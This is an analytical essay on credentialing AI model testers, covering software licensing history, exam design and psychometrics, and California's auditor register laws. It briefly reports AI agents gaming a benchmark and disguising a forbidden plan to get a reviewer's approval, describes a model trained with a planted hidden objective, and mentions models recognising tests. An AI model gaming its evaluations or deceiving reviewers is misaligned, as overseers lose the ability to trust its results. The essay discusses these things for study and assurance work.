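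ACM also asked a task force to study software that could endanger lives. Its two chairs reported the conclusions in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Nearly every state exempted engineers who worked for companies, so a licence would miss almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software. Candidates would first have to take an eight-hour exam in the fundamentals of engineering, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Licensing exams typically took three years to update, which was too slow for computing. They had also become entirely multiple-choice after candidates' legal challenges to subjective marking, and the task force doubted that this format could test the skill involved.

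Take-up was low from the start. A member of the Texas board's advisory committee reported in Communications of the ACM that the state had 44 licensed software engineers in May 2002. They had qualified partly because Texas waived the exams for people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree. After the board ended this waiver in 2006, candidates had to take an exam in another branch of engineering.

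Supporters expected a dedicated exam to change this. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Phillip Laplante predicted that at least ten states would require licences for some software engineers by 2013, and probably all states within a few years. NCEES, the council that runs America's engineering licence exams, introduced the Professional Engineer exam in software engineering in April 2013.

Only 81 people took the software engineering PE exam in its first five sittings, or about 16 a year, according to the NCEES announcement ending the exam. Another 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates from its member jurisdictions in two consecutive sittings, and after this review it decided to stop offering the exam after April 2019. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which helped develop the exam, reported in *NCEES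 Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) that 15 people took it for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering.

Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when state boards weren't regulating the profession. NCEES had also discussed how few software graduates took the fundamentals exam, a prerequisite for the software exam. Aaron Collins, a member of a licensing committee at the engineering society IEEE-USA, agreed that the fundamentals exam kept out many competent people. So ACM's task force had identified two of the main obstacles more than a decade before the software exam closed.

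Other engineers behaved similarly. In 2001 about 40% of civil engineers were licensed, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often work on buildings and roads, where state agencies accept designs only if a licensed engineer has authorised them. In *Get Software Right*, Jim Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, compared closing the software exam to giving up on licensing surgeons because too few had taken the test. But surgeons can't legally operate without a licence, whereas most software engineers could do their jobs without one.

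Too few engineers had licences for anyone to find out whether licensed engineers wrote better or worse software. The exam's failure suggests, though, that a similar exam for AI safety would attract few candidates if the law exempted company employees and its first paper covered physics that candidates never use. The AIGP grew without a legal requirement, but it has no prerequisites and its syllabus matches its candidates' work.

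### Is there a standard of care to enforce?

ACM's deepest objection was that nobody knew how to test for safe programming. When its advisory panel asked the Texas board why it wanted licences, the board's representatives said they wanted to assure public safety. In *Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, the council replied that software had no equivalent of building codes, so a licence would give people false confidence. Some readers disagreed, including one who wrote to the magazine that people already knew how to write safe programs and that society couldn't wait while researchers perfected the rules.

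Sharma answers that a profession can ban the worst practices before it settles everything else. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work, and malpractice law tolerates minority opinions that responsible experts support. This is a good argument for giving model testers basic duties. A code could already require them to keep complete logs, report every trial and disclose any sign that the model recognised the test. It could also forbid them to sign reports they believe are misleading.

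A code of that kind would help the engineer if her manager wanted to hide the number of trials, but it wouldn't settle whether 200 was enough. Sharma's model of a good professional standard is the American manual for diagnosing mental disorders, one version of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. AI safety has far fewer experts, and their methods may change before they finish a similar standard.

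If the profession is slow to set a standard, others may set one instead. ACM's task force warned that juries would decide which conduct was negligent, and that insurers would then reward engineers for avoiding it. An engineer might run a test because it is easy to defend in court, even if she would learn more about the model from a less familiar one.

### Who signs for a team's work?

Large teams build AI models, so licensing everyone involved would be impractical. The task force asked whether a software licence should cover designers, coders, testers, project managers or even people who use spreadsheets. Construction is simpler because only the engineer who authorises the design needs a licence, however many people worked on it.

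Sharma wants the AI field to copy this, and cites the collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people in 1981. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change and assumed that a colleague would catch any mistakes. He argued that each engineer answered only for their own part, but a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for the whole structure.

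Requiring one person to sign makes it harder for everyone to blame someone else, but it works less well if that person can't check what they approve. A structural engineer can recalculate the load on a beam, but nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and confirm in the same way that it won't deceive people. It would be fairer if the engineer testing the model certified only that she ran the trials as described, reported all the results and drew only conclusions that they support. An executive would separately sign the decision to launch, so if he launched after 200 trials against her advice, the record would show it.

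### Would a licence shift the blame from firms?

A company could use a licensed engineer to deflect blame. After a disaster, it could point to her signature and say it had relied on a qualified professional. She might lose her career over a launch date her employer had set.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, show the limits of focusing on individual engineers. According to reports that Choi cites, Boeing gave the flight control software more authority late in the design, and its managers didn't tell regulators or pilots. Boeing said it had followed the proper certification process. Licensing the programmers wouldn't have made the managers disclose the change, although a licensed engineer might have had firmer grounds to object.

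Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, which would give managers a reason not to pressure them. Premiums could be high. In 2002, ACM's task force put them at up to $50,000 a year in some professions, even for people with good claims records. No engineer could personally compensate everyone a widely used model might harm, so any licensing law would need to keep the company liable too. Strict liability for the company would do this more directly than a licence, because victims wouldn't have to work out which employee had been careless. Governments could also license organisations rather than individuals, as California's proposal for independent verification organisations would.

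### Could developers move elsewhere?

Opponents of the Texas licence warned that it would drive companies out of the state. The advisory committee member knew of no evidence that it had, but Texas was a weak test of that warning. The state had licensed only 44 software engineers by then, and the council complained that the scheme applied to consultants rather than to employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. An AI developer would have more reason to leave if it had to spend an extra fortnight testing before every launch.

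Sharma proposes a federal licence, which American developers couldn't avoid by moving to a more lenient state, though they could still move abroad. A government can reduce the incentive to move abroad by requiring an approved evaluation for any model sold in the country, wherever it was built. BCS's scheme would do something similar for government contracts.

Foreign engineers would then need a way to qualify. Texas introduced its experience waiver to make licensing easier for Canadian and Mexican engineers under a trade agreement, so licensing boards can adapt to cross-border work. But experience is a poor substitute for an exam in a field as young as AI safety, where hardly anyone has 12 years of it. A rule about sales also wouldn't apply to a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

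## How could technical safety skill be assessed?

Examiners could probably assess skill in model testing with a practical exam followed by an oral one, although expert grading would make the exams expensive. Assessing whether someone has original research ideas or will report a result their employer dislikes would be much harder.

### Building the exam

Designing an exam starts with a job analysis, but what the job involves is still unsettled in AI assurance. *One year on*, a notice from the British trade association techUK for a summit in September 2026, lists the lack of an agreed competency framework among the sector's problems. A consortium chaired by BCS is drafting a framework. The summit's session on the draft was due to build on work by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on the competencies that AI auditors need.

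One exam for everybody in AI assurance would cover several different jobs. *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), published by the English accountancy body ICAEW, reports on a panel where the consultant Cari Miller divided the work into assessing an organisation's oversight, a system's performance and a system's design. She thought performance work needed a data scientist, while the governance side might suit an organisational psychologist. Engineers who test models for deception do mostly performance work, so their exam should be based on an analysis of that job alone.

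Examiners use the job analysis to draw up a blueprint, which sets how much each part of the job counts towards the final mark. For model testers, they might give 30% of the marks to designing tests, 20% to running and debugging them, 25% to analysing the results and 25% to explaining their limits. They then write tasks to fit the blueprint and try them out on people whose ability they already know. If strong testers do no better than weak ones on a task, the examiners drop it.

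Certifiers often set the pass mark with the Angoff method. Each expert on a panel imagines a tester who is only just competent and estimates her chance of getting each item right. Suppose candidates are given a report with eight errors to find, and the panel's average estimates are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. These add up to 5, so the pass mark is five errors found. The experts need to agree on what "just competent" means, and in a field this young they would have to debate that first.

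Graders need a written scoring guide, and at least two of them should mark each practical task without seeing each other's marks. For renewal, the certifier could set a short new task every two years, which would test current skill better than a record of webinars attended.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is how well a test score predicts or reflects the competence that examiners want to measure. Reliability is how consistent a test's results are across graders, versions and occasions. A typing test could be very reliable, but it wouldn't show whether a candidate can detect deception in a model.

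Low reliability hides validity. If neither the exam nor the measure of job performance is perfectly consistent, the correlation between them comes out lower than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam × reliability of performance measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6, the exam's reliability is 0.8 and the reliability of supervisors' ratings is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.4, or about 0.38. A certifier who saw 0.38 might think the exam was poor, when most of the loss came from the ratings. Correcting only for the ratings' unreliability gives 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.54. This figure is more useful because employers care about true performance but have only candidates' actual exam scores.

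Extra graders improve reliability, with diminishing returns. If one grader's marks have a reliability of r, the average of k graders' marks has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.6, two graders reach 0.75 and three reach 0.82. But extra graders can't correct for luck in which task a candidate gets. If she gets a model with a fault she studied last month, every grader will see the same excellent work. Examiners can only reduce that kind of luck by setting more tasks.

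### Which selection methods predict job performance

Psychologists have studied for decades how well different hiring methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined earlier summaries of this research in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and concluded that most of the usual figures were too high. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares their estimates with those that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The last column below uses the newer estimates to show what percentage of the people hired would be in the better half at the job if an employer hired the half of applicants with the best scores. Picking at random would give 50%.

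| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Hires in the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

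The percentages are based on the assumption that scores and performance both follow a normal distribution. Even with the best method, an employer is wrong about more than a third of its hires, so no single test should determine who may do safety work.

Much of the revision concerns a correction for range restriction. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will vary little, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues calculate that when a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores falls to 60% of the spread among all applicants, so researchers should multiply the correlation by about 1.67. Earlier summaries applied this large correction to all the studies, but in about 80% of them researchers had tested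 existing employees, whom the company had usually hired by some other method. In that situation the spread would rarely fall below 90%, and the correction should be small.

The critics mostly object to the new figure for cognitive ability. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that 88% of the studies behind it used one US government test. The test's manual gives the spread of scores in every sample, and those spreads were narrow even among existing employees. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that employees' scores typically have about 70% of the normal spread on cognitive tests but about 90% on personality tests, so it can't be right to omit the range restriction correction for every method. In a reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett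 and colleagues say they favour correcting whenever researchers have the necessary information, but that studies often don't report how the employees were originally hired.

A later paper, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), also gives a low figure for cognitive ability, 0.22, based on studies from this century. Ones and Viswesvaran had criticised an early version of that analysis for leaving out the same correction, so the paper doesn't settle the argument.

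The argument matters less for a safety credential because both sets of estimates support having candidates do a piece of the job and asking them all the same interview questions. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, another critical reply, notes that work samples had the highest validity even in the 1998 figures.

The averages also hide large differences between studies. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues give a range of 0.18 to 0.66 for the middle 80% of true values, and they suspect that careless design explains part of this spread. None of these figures comes from AI safety. They also mostly rely on supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may never find out that a tester missed a deceptive model.

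### Choosing a format

Examiners could use several formats, each of which shows something different about a model tester:

| Format | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice test | Knowledge of methods and terms | Examiners supply the answers, so candidates never have to frame a problem |
| Timed practical exam | Ability to do a set task alone | Few tasks, so luck matters, and some people can't clear a whole day |
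| Portfolio | Sustained work on real problems | Readers can't easily tell who did what, or compare one portfolio with another |
| Oral defence | Understanding of one's own choices | Confident speakers may score too well |
| Supervised practice | Everyday work over months | It depends on one supervisor's opinion, and candidates need the job first |

An hour of multiple-choice questions on statistics and experimental design would be a sensible first stage in assessing technical safety skill. Job knowledge tests predict performance about as well as structured interviews do, and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers for almost nothing. However, a pass should not be treated as proof that the candidate can run a safety test.

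Portfolios and oral exams work better together. If a candidate submits a paper with six authors, an examiner can ask why the team abandoned its first design, or what happened to the trials missing from the appendix. A candidate who only fixed the code will probably struggle to answer.

Supervised practice would give the best evidence of skill, but certifiers often reduce it to a count of hours. PECB, for instance, requires five years' experience and 300 hours of project work for its full AI security credential. Years of experience are the weakest predictor in the table above. Supervisors' ratings of overall performance are also limited, with an average reliability of 0.61 for ordinary jobs and 0.46 for managers, according to Sackett and colleagues.

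A practical test may be no fairer than other formats. In American research compiled by Sackett and colleagues, the gap between white and Black people's average scores was 0.67 standard deviations on work samples and 0.23 on structured interviews. A certifier would need to check its own results for such gaps and find out what causes them.

### Practical exams in computer security

Computer security has exams in which candidates do the job for a day. The best known is probably the OSCP, for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The training company OffSec gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack a small simulated network under supervision, then another 24 hours to submit a report. The exam is open-book, so candidates can consult their notes. According to OffSec's guide, it has no prerequisites, so a self-taught candidate can earn the credential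 by passing.

Candidates prove each break-in by retrieving a "flag", a piece of text hidden on the machine. To pass, they need both enough flags and a satisfactory report, according to *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) by the security firm SpecterOps. Three stand-alone machines are worth 60 points in total. Pentest Notes' *OSCP Preparation*, a set of personal study notes, gives the pass mark as 70 out of 100, in which case those three alone wouldn't be enough.

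Similar exams now exist for AI security. The training company Practical DevSecOps sells the Certified AI Security Professional (CAISP), which sets candidates five practical challenges and gives them 24 hours to write a report. In *CAISP vs. AIGP*, a promotional comparison on the company's website, Kumar contrasts this with the AIGP's multiple-choice format and claims, without naming a study, that practices taught on the course have cut AI vulnerabilities by up to 78%. The certificate never expires, even though attacks on AI systems change every few months. 8kSec, a competing company, gives candidates 24 hours to attack a set of AI systems and another 24 to write a report. It bases the result on the report, including the evidence for each weakness and the advice on fixing it.

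An exam for model testers could copy the open-book format, realistic task and compulsory report of OffSec's exams, but their length is harder to justify. OffSec's *Which exams are proctored* lists several exams that last 48 hours and one that lasts 72, and few parents of small children could manage either. A tester's job rarely requires working through the night, so an eight-hour task would probably measure the same skill.

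Safety testing has no direct equivalent of a flag, because nobody can look up whether an ordinary AI model is honest. Examiners would have to build a known answer into the model.

### Searching a model for a planted objective

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. It planted a hidden objective in a model during training and had teams search for it. Anthropic knew the objective, so it could tell whether a team had found it.

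The exercise would need several changes before it could serve as an exam. A team's success doesn't show what each member contributed, so candidates would have to work alone or defend their own part afterwards. Every candidate would need the same access, because searching a model's training data is a very different task from talking to the finished model. The certifier would also need a stock of models with different objectives, since candidates could pass by reading about an objective that was already public. Keeping those models equally difficult would take trial runs with experienced testers.

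Some of the models should have no hidden objective. Otherwise, a candidate could correctly report a problem without running any tests. Including these models also makes her decide when she has tested enough, as an engineer has to at work.

Examiners should mark the evidence as well as the answer, because a candidate might guess correctly after a few suspicious replies. Still, a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training, and experts could only guess at the difference until they had studied more accidental cases.

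### Many small tests

A proposal called Blackbelt would replace the single large exam with many small tests, one for each alignment skill. People would have to pass the easier tests before attempting those that build on them. A candidate might summarise a technical report in 100 words or prove a particular mathematical result. Active members who had already passed would judge new attempts. For one of the hardest tests, a candidate might have to convince several alignment researchers that her research plan would work.

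The small tests would show a beginner what to learn next, and anyone who disagreed with the choice of skills could set up a rival tree. Whoever created a test would have to pass it first, which would discourage impossible tasks.

Outside employers would find the results hard to use. If a competent person had a 90% chance of passing each test, her chance of passing ten at the first attempt would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She could retake the tests she failed and lose only time, but weaker candidates could do the same. Someone with a 20% chance on each attempt would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. OffSec limits this problem by requiring a wait of four to 12 weeks before a retake, according to Coursera. Blackbelt's judges would also change with their activity on the site, so a badge earned in March might reflect a different standard from one earned in June.

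Small tests can also miss the ability to combine skills. The hospital programmer might pass separate tests in coding, statistics and report-writing, yet design an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Blackbelt seems better suited to practice than to certification.

### An exam for model evaluators

A credential for people who test models could combine four tasks over two days. Suppose the hospital programmer takes it.

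An exam could give a candidate two hours to find eight errors that examiners have planted in a 12-page report, which claims that a company's customer service model doesn't deceive users. One error is that the report treats 400 trials as independent results, although they came from running 40 prompts ten times each. Another is that the scoring program counts the model's honest mistakes as deception. The candidate gets a point for each error whose importance she explains and loses half a point for each objection to something correct. If she explains six errors and raises two false alarms, she scores 5, which is enough to pass if the panel set the pass mark at 5 beforehand. Examiners will sometimes make mistakes they didn't intend, and a candidate who spots one should get credit for it.

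**Testing an unfamiliar model.** She then has eight hours and a fixed number of runs to test a model she hasn't seen. The examiners have trained it to exaggerate a product's warranty when its instructions mention sales targets. She asks about warranties in 400 conversations that mention a target and 400 that don't. The model gives a false answer in 72 of the first group (18%) and 16 of the second (4%). The difference is far too large to be chance, so ordinary ignorance can't explain it. She should also check whether the model states the warranty correctly when nothing prompts it to exaggerate. The examiners mark her design, code and logs as well as her conclusion.

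A candidate could be given an hour to write a page on the limits of her work. Suppose she tested a model on customer refunds and found no deception in 400 independent trials. When a test finds no cases, a common rule of thumb sets the upper 95% limit at 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 0.75% here. A good answer would say that the model might still deceive as many as one customer in 133 in conversations like these, and that the trials cover only refunds. It would also consider whether the model had recognised the test. A candidate who writes that the model "is honest about refunds" should lose marks, however good her code was.

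Two examiners question the candidate about her conclusions for 45 minutes. They ask every candidate the same core questions and mark the answers separately, because structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones. Then they give her a new fact, such as that the false answers disappear when the prompts are worded more casually. She has to explain how this affects her conclusion and which test she would run next. The conversation also helps confirm that she did the work herself.

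### Grading time

These tasks would take about seven hours of expert time per candidate, assuming two examiners and a good scoring guide:

| Task | Candidate's time | Time for each examiner | Time for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted errors | 2 h | 20 min | 40 min |
| Testing an unfamiliar model | 8 h | 90 min | 3 h |
| Stating the limits | 1 h | 20 min | 40 min |
| Oral defence | 45 min | 60 min | 2 h |
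| Settling disagreements | None | 20 min | 40 min |
| **Total** | **11 h 45 min** | **3 h 30 min** | **7 h** |

These are guesses, and code would probably take longer to mark in a trial. At $150 an hour, grading alone would cost $1,050 per candidate, more than the AIGP's $799 fee for non-members. Grading 200 candidates would take 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks for one person, and the graders could otherwise spend that time testing models.

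The certifier could save money by letting only candidates who pass the first task continue. If half the candidates passed, the average grading time per candidate would fall from seven hours to just under four, and the average cost would be about $575. The first task would need to be a fair filter, since a good tester who reads slowly might never reach the practical.

The certifier should spend some of the money on borderline cases. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 marks and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error in a candidate's score is 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 marks. A candidate two marks below the pass mark could easily have passed on another day, so a third examiner should review her work. That review can correct for a harsh grader but not for a task that happened to suit her badly, so the certifier should also offer her a retake with a different model.

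The certifier would still have to find out whether the exam works. It could collect evaluations that candidates carried out a year after the exam and have experts grade them without seeing the candidates' names. If the observed correlation between exam scores and these grades were 0.38, the certifier would need about 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting a relationship. The sample should include some people who failed, because leaving them out would restrict the range of scores and make the exam look less predictive than it is.

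### What AI leaves for people to do

AI systems can already do some of the work that an exam might certify. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that invented training methods to correct ten known faults in models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For comparison, they recruited 28 people who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults.

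The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could see their scores and try again, whereas the people had one attempt. Chen and colleagues decline to treat it as a direct contest. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, which inflates it. If 150 methods all had a true score of 40 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3, the highest measured score would be about 48 by chance. Still, an exam that asked candidates to improve a model's score on a public benchmark would certify a skill that employers can increasingly buy from agents for a few dollars.

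People would still have to decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues could automate the search because other researchers had already built tests for all ten faults, and Chen's team warns that its results may not extend to research that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when such research is automated, it could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving people confident that a dangerous model was safe.

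Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that a reviewer would approve it. An AI monitor found these cases, so people may not be needed to catch the obvious ones. But these agents didn't try very hard to hide their cheating, and one that did could be much harder to catch.

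An exam could reflect this by letting candidates use AI and testing how well they supervise it. For the first task, the programmer might get the complete records of an automated research project instead of a written report. She would have to notice that the winning method was a lucky repeat and that the benchmark never tested the behaviour the customer cares about. AI systems will get better at this too, so a certifier should try its tasks on current models each year and drop any task a model can reliably do without help.

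### Originality and integrity

Research originality is hard to test because good researchers often fail. For three of the seven faults that the human researchers worked on, none of their ideas scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. Everyone who chose those faults would have failed an exam marked on results, even though they had published on the subject. Most would presumably have done better after seeing their first results, but useful research can take months of such attempts.

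Marking ideas for novelty instead would reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues had an AI judge score how novel each method was, and in two extra runs they accepted only methods the judge rated highly. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for one fault and from 42 to 66 for another. In a broader check of the models' behaviour, the more novel methods did much better on one fault and worse on the other. A panel of human experts might judge novelty more sensibly, but its members could also reject an idea because it contradicted their own work.

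Technical safety skill also includes choosing which questions to research, and candidates can't demonstrate this by answering questions someone else has set. A funder would learn more from reading what a researcher has written over several years.

Integrity is difficult to test because candidates know that someone is watching. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest, from typical performance over a long period. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a radio while an observer completed a checklist. That is a good way to find out whether a soldier can repair a radio, but not whether he bothers to when nobody is around, and an exam for model testers would have the same limit.

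Employers use written integrity tests, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that these have an average validity of 0.31 for predicting overall job performance. Results vary widely between studies, and the average doesn't show that someone with a high score would refuse to hide failed trials from a client. Examiners could tempt candidates by making it easy to delete inconvenient results, but most candidates would guess that they were being tested, which is much the same problem engineers have with a model that recognises a test.

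After the exam, a certifier could get better evidence by choosing a few certificate holders at random each year, rerunning some of their tests from the saved code and logs, and comparing the results with what they reported. This would be difficult for confidential work, since the developer would have to give the certifier access to the model.

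## Who would rely on a safety credential, and who could issue it?

Regulators, and companies with no technical staff, would benefit most from a personal safety credential. But the credential alone wouldn't guarantee a reliable evaluation, because a skilled evaluator (someone who tests AI models) can still write a poor report if the developer limits her access or she is afraid of losing its business. California has passed the first American rules on who may audit AI, but they don't include a test of skill. A professional body with working evaluators as examiners would probably be the best issuer of a credential that includes one.

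### What each party needs to know

Suppose the hospital programmer spends a few years testing models at a developer, passes a practical exam in model testing, and sets up an evaluation firm with one colleague. Several kinds of people might act on her certificate, and each wants to know something different:

| Relying party | What it needs to know | What her certificate would add |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Whether she tests well and can keep secrets | Good evidence of skill, little about secrecy |
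| Funder | Whether her next project will be useful | Evidence that she can carry it out |
| Regulator | Whether her report on a particular model is right | Evidence that one of its authors was competent |
| Court | Whether she is an expert and used a sound method | Some support for calling her an expert |
| Insurer | How much her testing reduces the chance of a claim | Nothing, until there are claims to compare |
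| The public | Whether the model is safe | Very little |

Developers already test the people they hire, but outside evaluators are not their employees. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company. A developer that let an evaluator in would worry about leaks as well as skill, because the evaluator might see an unreleased model or the company's plans. The developer would learn more about the risk of leaks from a background check than from an exam.

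A charity deciding whether to fund a safety researcher can read her previous study. A certificate would matter most for her first grant, when she has no earlier work to judge. Even then, it wouldn't show whether she had chosen a question worth answering.

Regulators need to know more than whether a tester is competent. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that a model was appropriately tested for safety before release. An official reading the programmer's report would need to know that she was competent, was free to report a failure, and had enough access to the model. Her certificate covers only her competence, and the official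 would also need to know how much of the testing she did herself.

US federal courts can accept someone as an expert witness for their knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a certificate would be one of several ways to qualify. The judge would still have to consider whether the witness's method was reliable, and could exclude testimony from a well-qualified tester who ran 200 trials when she needed 3,000.

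An insurer would want to estimate how much money the certificate would save it. Suppose it covers a developer for $10 million and expects a full claim in 2% of years, which costs it an average of $200,000 a year. If better testing could prevent a quarter of those claims, and certified testers would prevent half of the preventable ones, the certificate would save the insurer $25,000 a year, some of which it could pass on as a discount. Both fractions are invented, and a real insurer would need years of claims to estimate them.

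Most people will never read an evaluation of an AI model. A well-known credential might give them a reason to trust the evaluator, but they could easily assume that a model is safe because the person who tested it is qualified.

### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said the state couldn't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

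Her law, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. An auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation, so the programmer could register her firm.

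The firm would pay an annual fee and give the agency:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in up to 500 words;
- its standard procedure, including the standards it follows and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

Registration therefore records certifications but doesn't test competence. The programmer could list her practical exam, and a rival could list a weekend course or nothing. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to rank these credentials or check their relevance, and it lists no grounds for rejecting a firm that pays and submits the information.

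The firm's legal duty to be competent begins when it starts an audit. It must assign people who, between them, have the knowledge and skills the job needs, and it must follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. If someone reports a breach, the agency may investigate, give the firm written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem, and then remove it from the register. So the state would usually discover an incompetent auditor only if someone reported a bad audit.

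The agency can adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, which might allow it to require an exam later. Until then, a firm can register without showing that it can do the work, even though the register works as a licence from 2029, when unregistered firms can't legally sell covered audits.

The only personal credential with much legal weight in AB 1405 is an accountant's licence. The law treats accountants licensed in California as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the contents of reports, provided they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accountants' professional code also requires competence, so an accountant who knew nothing about AI couldn't properly take on a technical audit alone. Legislators could rely on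 an existing profession for accountants, but the programmer doesn't belong to one.

Many safety tests may fall outside AB 1405. An engineer who tests his employer's models probably isn't assessing them on behalf of a third party. An outside firm's test for deception would count as a covered audit only if it assessed something the developer needed to comply with state law. AB 1405 also doesn't require anyone to commission an audit.

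The law could also mislead customers. A registered auditor must show its registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. The state must publish a statement on the agency's website that registration is not an endorsement, but someone who sees only the advertisement could reasonably take the number for official approval.

### A voluntary status for verification organisations

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a higher status that auditors can apply for. The agency may designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McNerney's office.

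Some descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. A California Assembly committee analysis covers an earlier version that would have set up a state AI commission, and the summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still mentions that commission. The enacted text further down the same page gives the work to the Government Operations Agency instead.

An applicant has to submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. In setting its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether the organisation:

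- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods for doing so;
- employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise";
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- stays independent of the company it assesses.

This comes closer to a competence test than anything in AB 1405, but it applies to organisations. The agency has to decide what counts as sufficient expertise, and a personal credential could help it do so. The agency could accept certified testers as one form of proof, alongside published evaluations and past work, but like an employer, it shouldn't require certification while the exam is new.

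The agency must convene working groups on its standards and criteria, and the groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know how developers test models, but they will also help choose the standards for people who may later examine their employers.

The procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, missing records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. IVOs must also report each year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, though they can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

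SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an auditor's use of a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it. The incentive to pay for an audit is therefore mainly legal, since it may help the developer defend itself in court.

### When the register opens

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives a deadline of 1 December 2027 for section 11549.82, which sets up AB 1405's register, and 1 May 2027 for section 8898.1 of the Government Code, which is part of SB 813. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives the correct date for the register in its closing list but mistakenly gives the May date in its main text.

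| Step | Deadline or start date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors from covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

The ban is in a separate section of AB 1405 that the order doesn't affect. If the agency meets its new deadline, auditors will have 13 months to register voluntarily before registration becomes mandatory.

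### What the November report recommended

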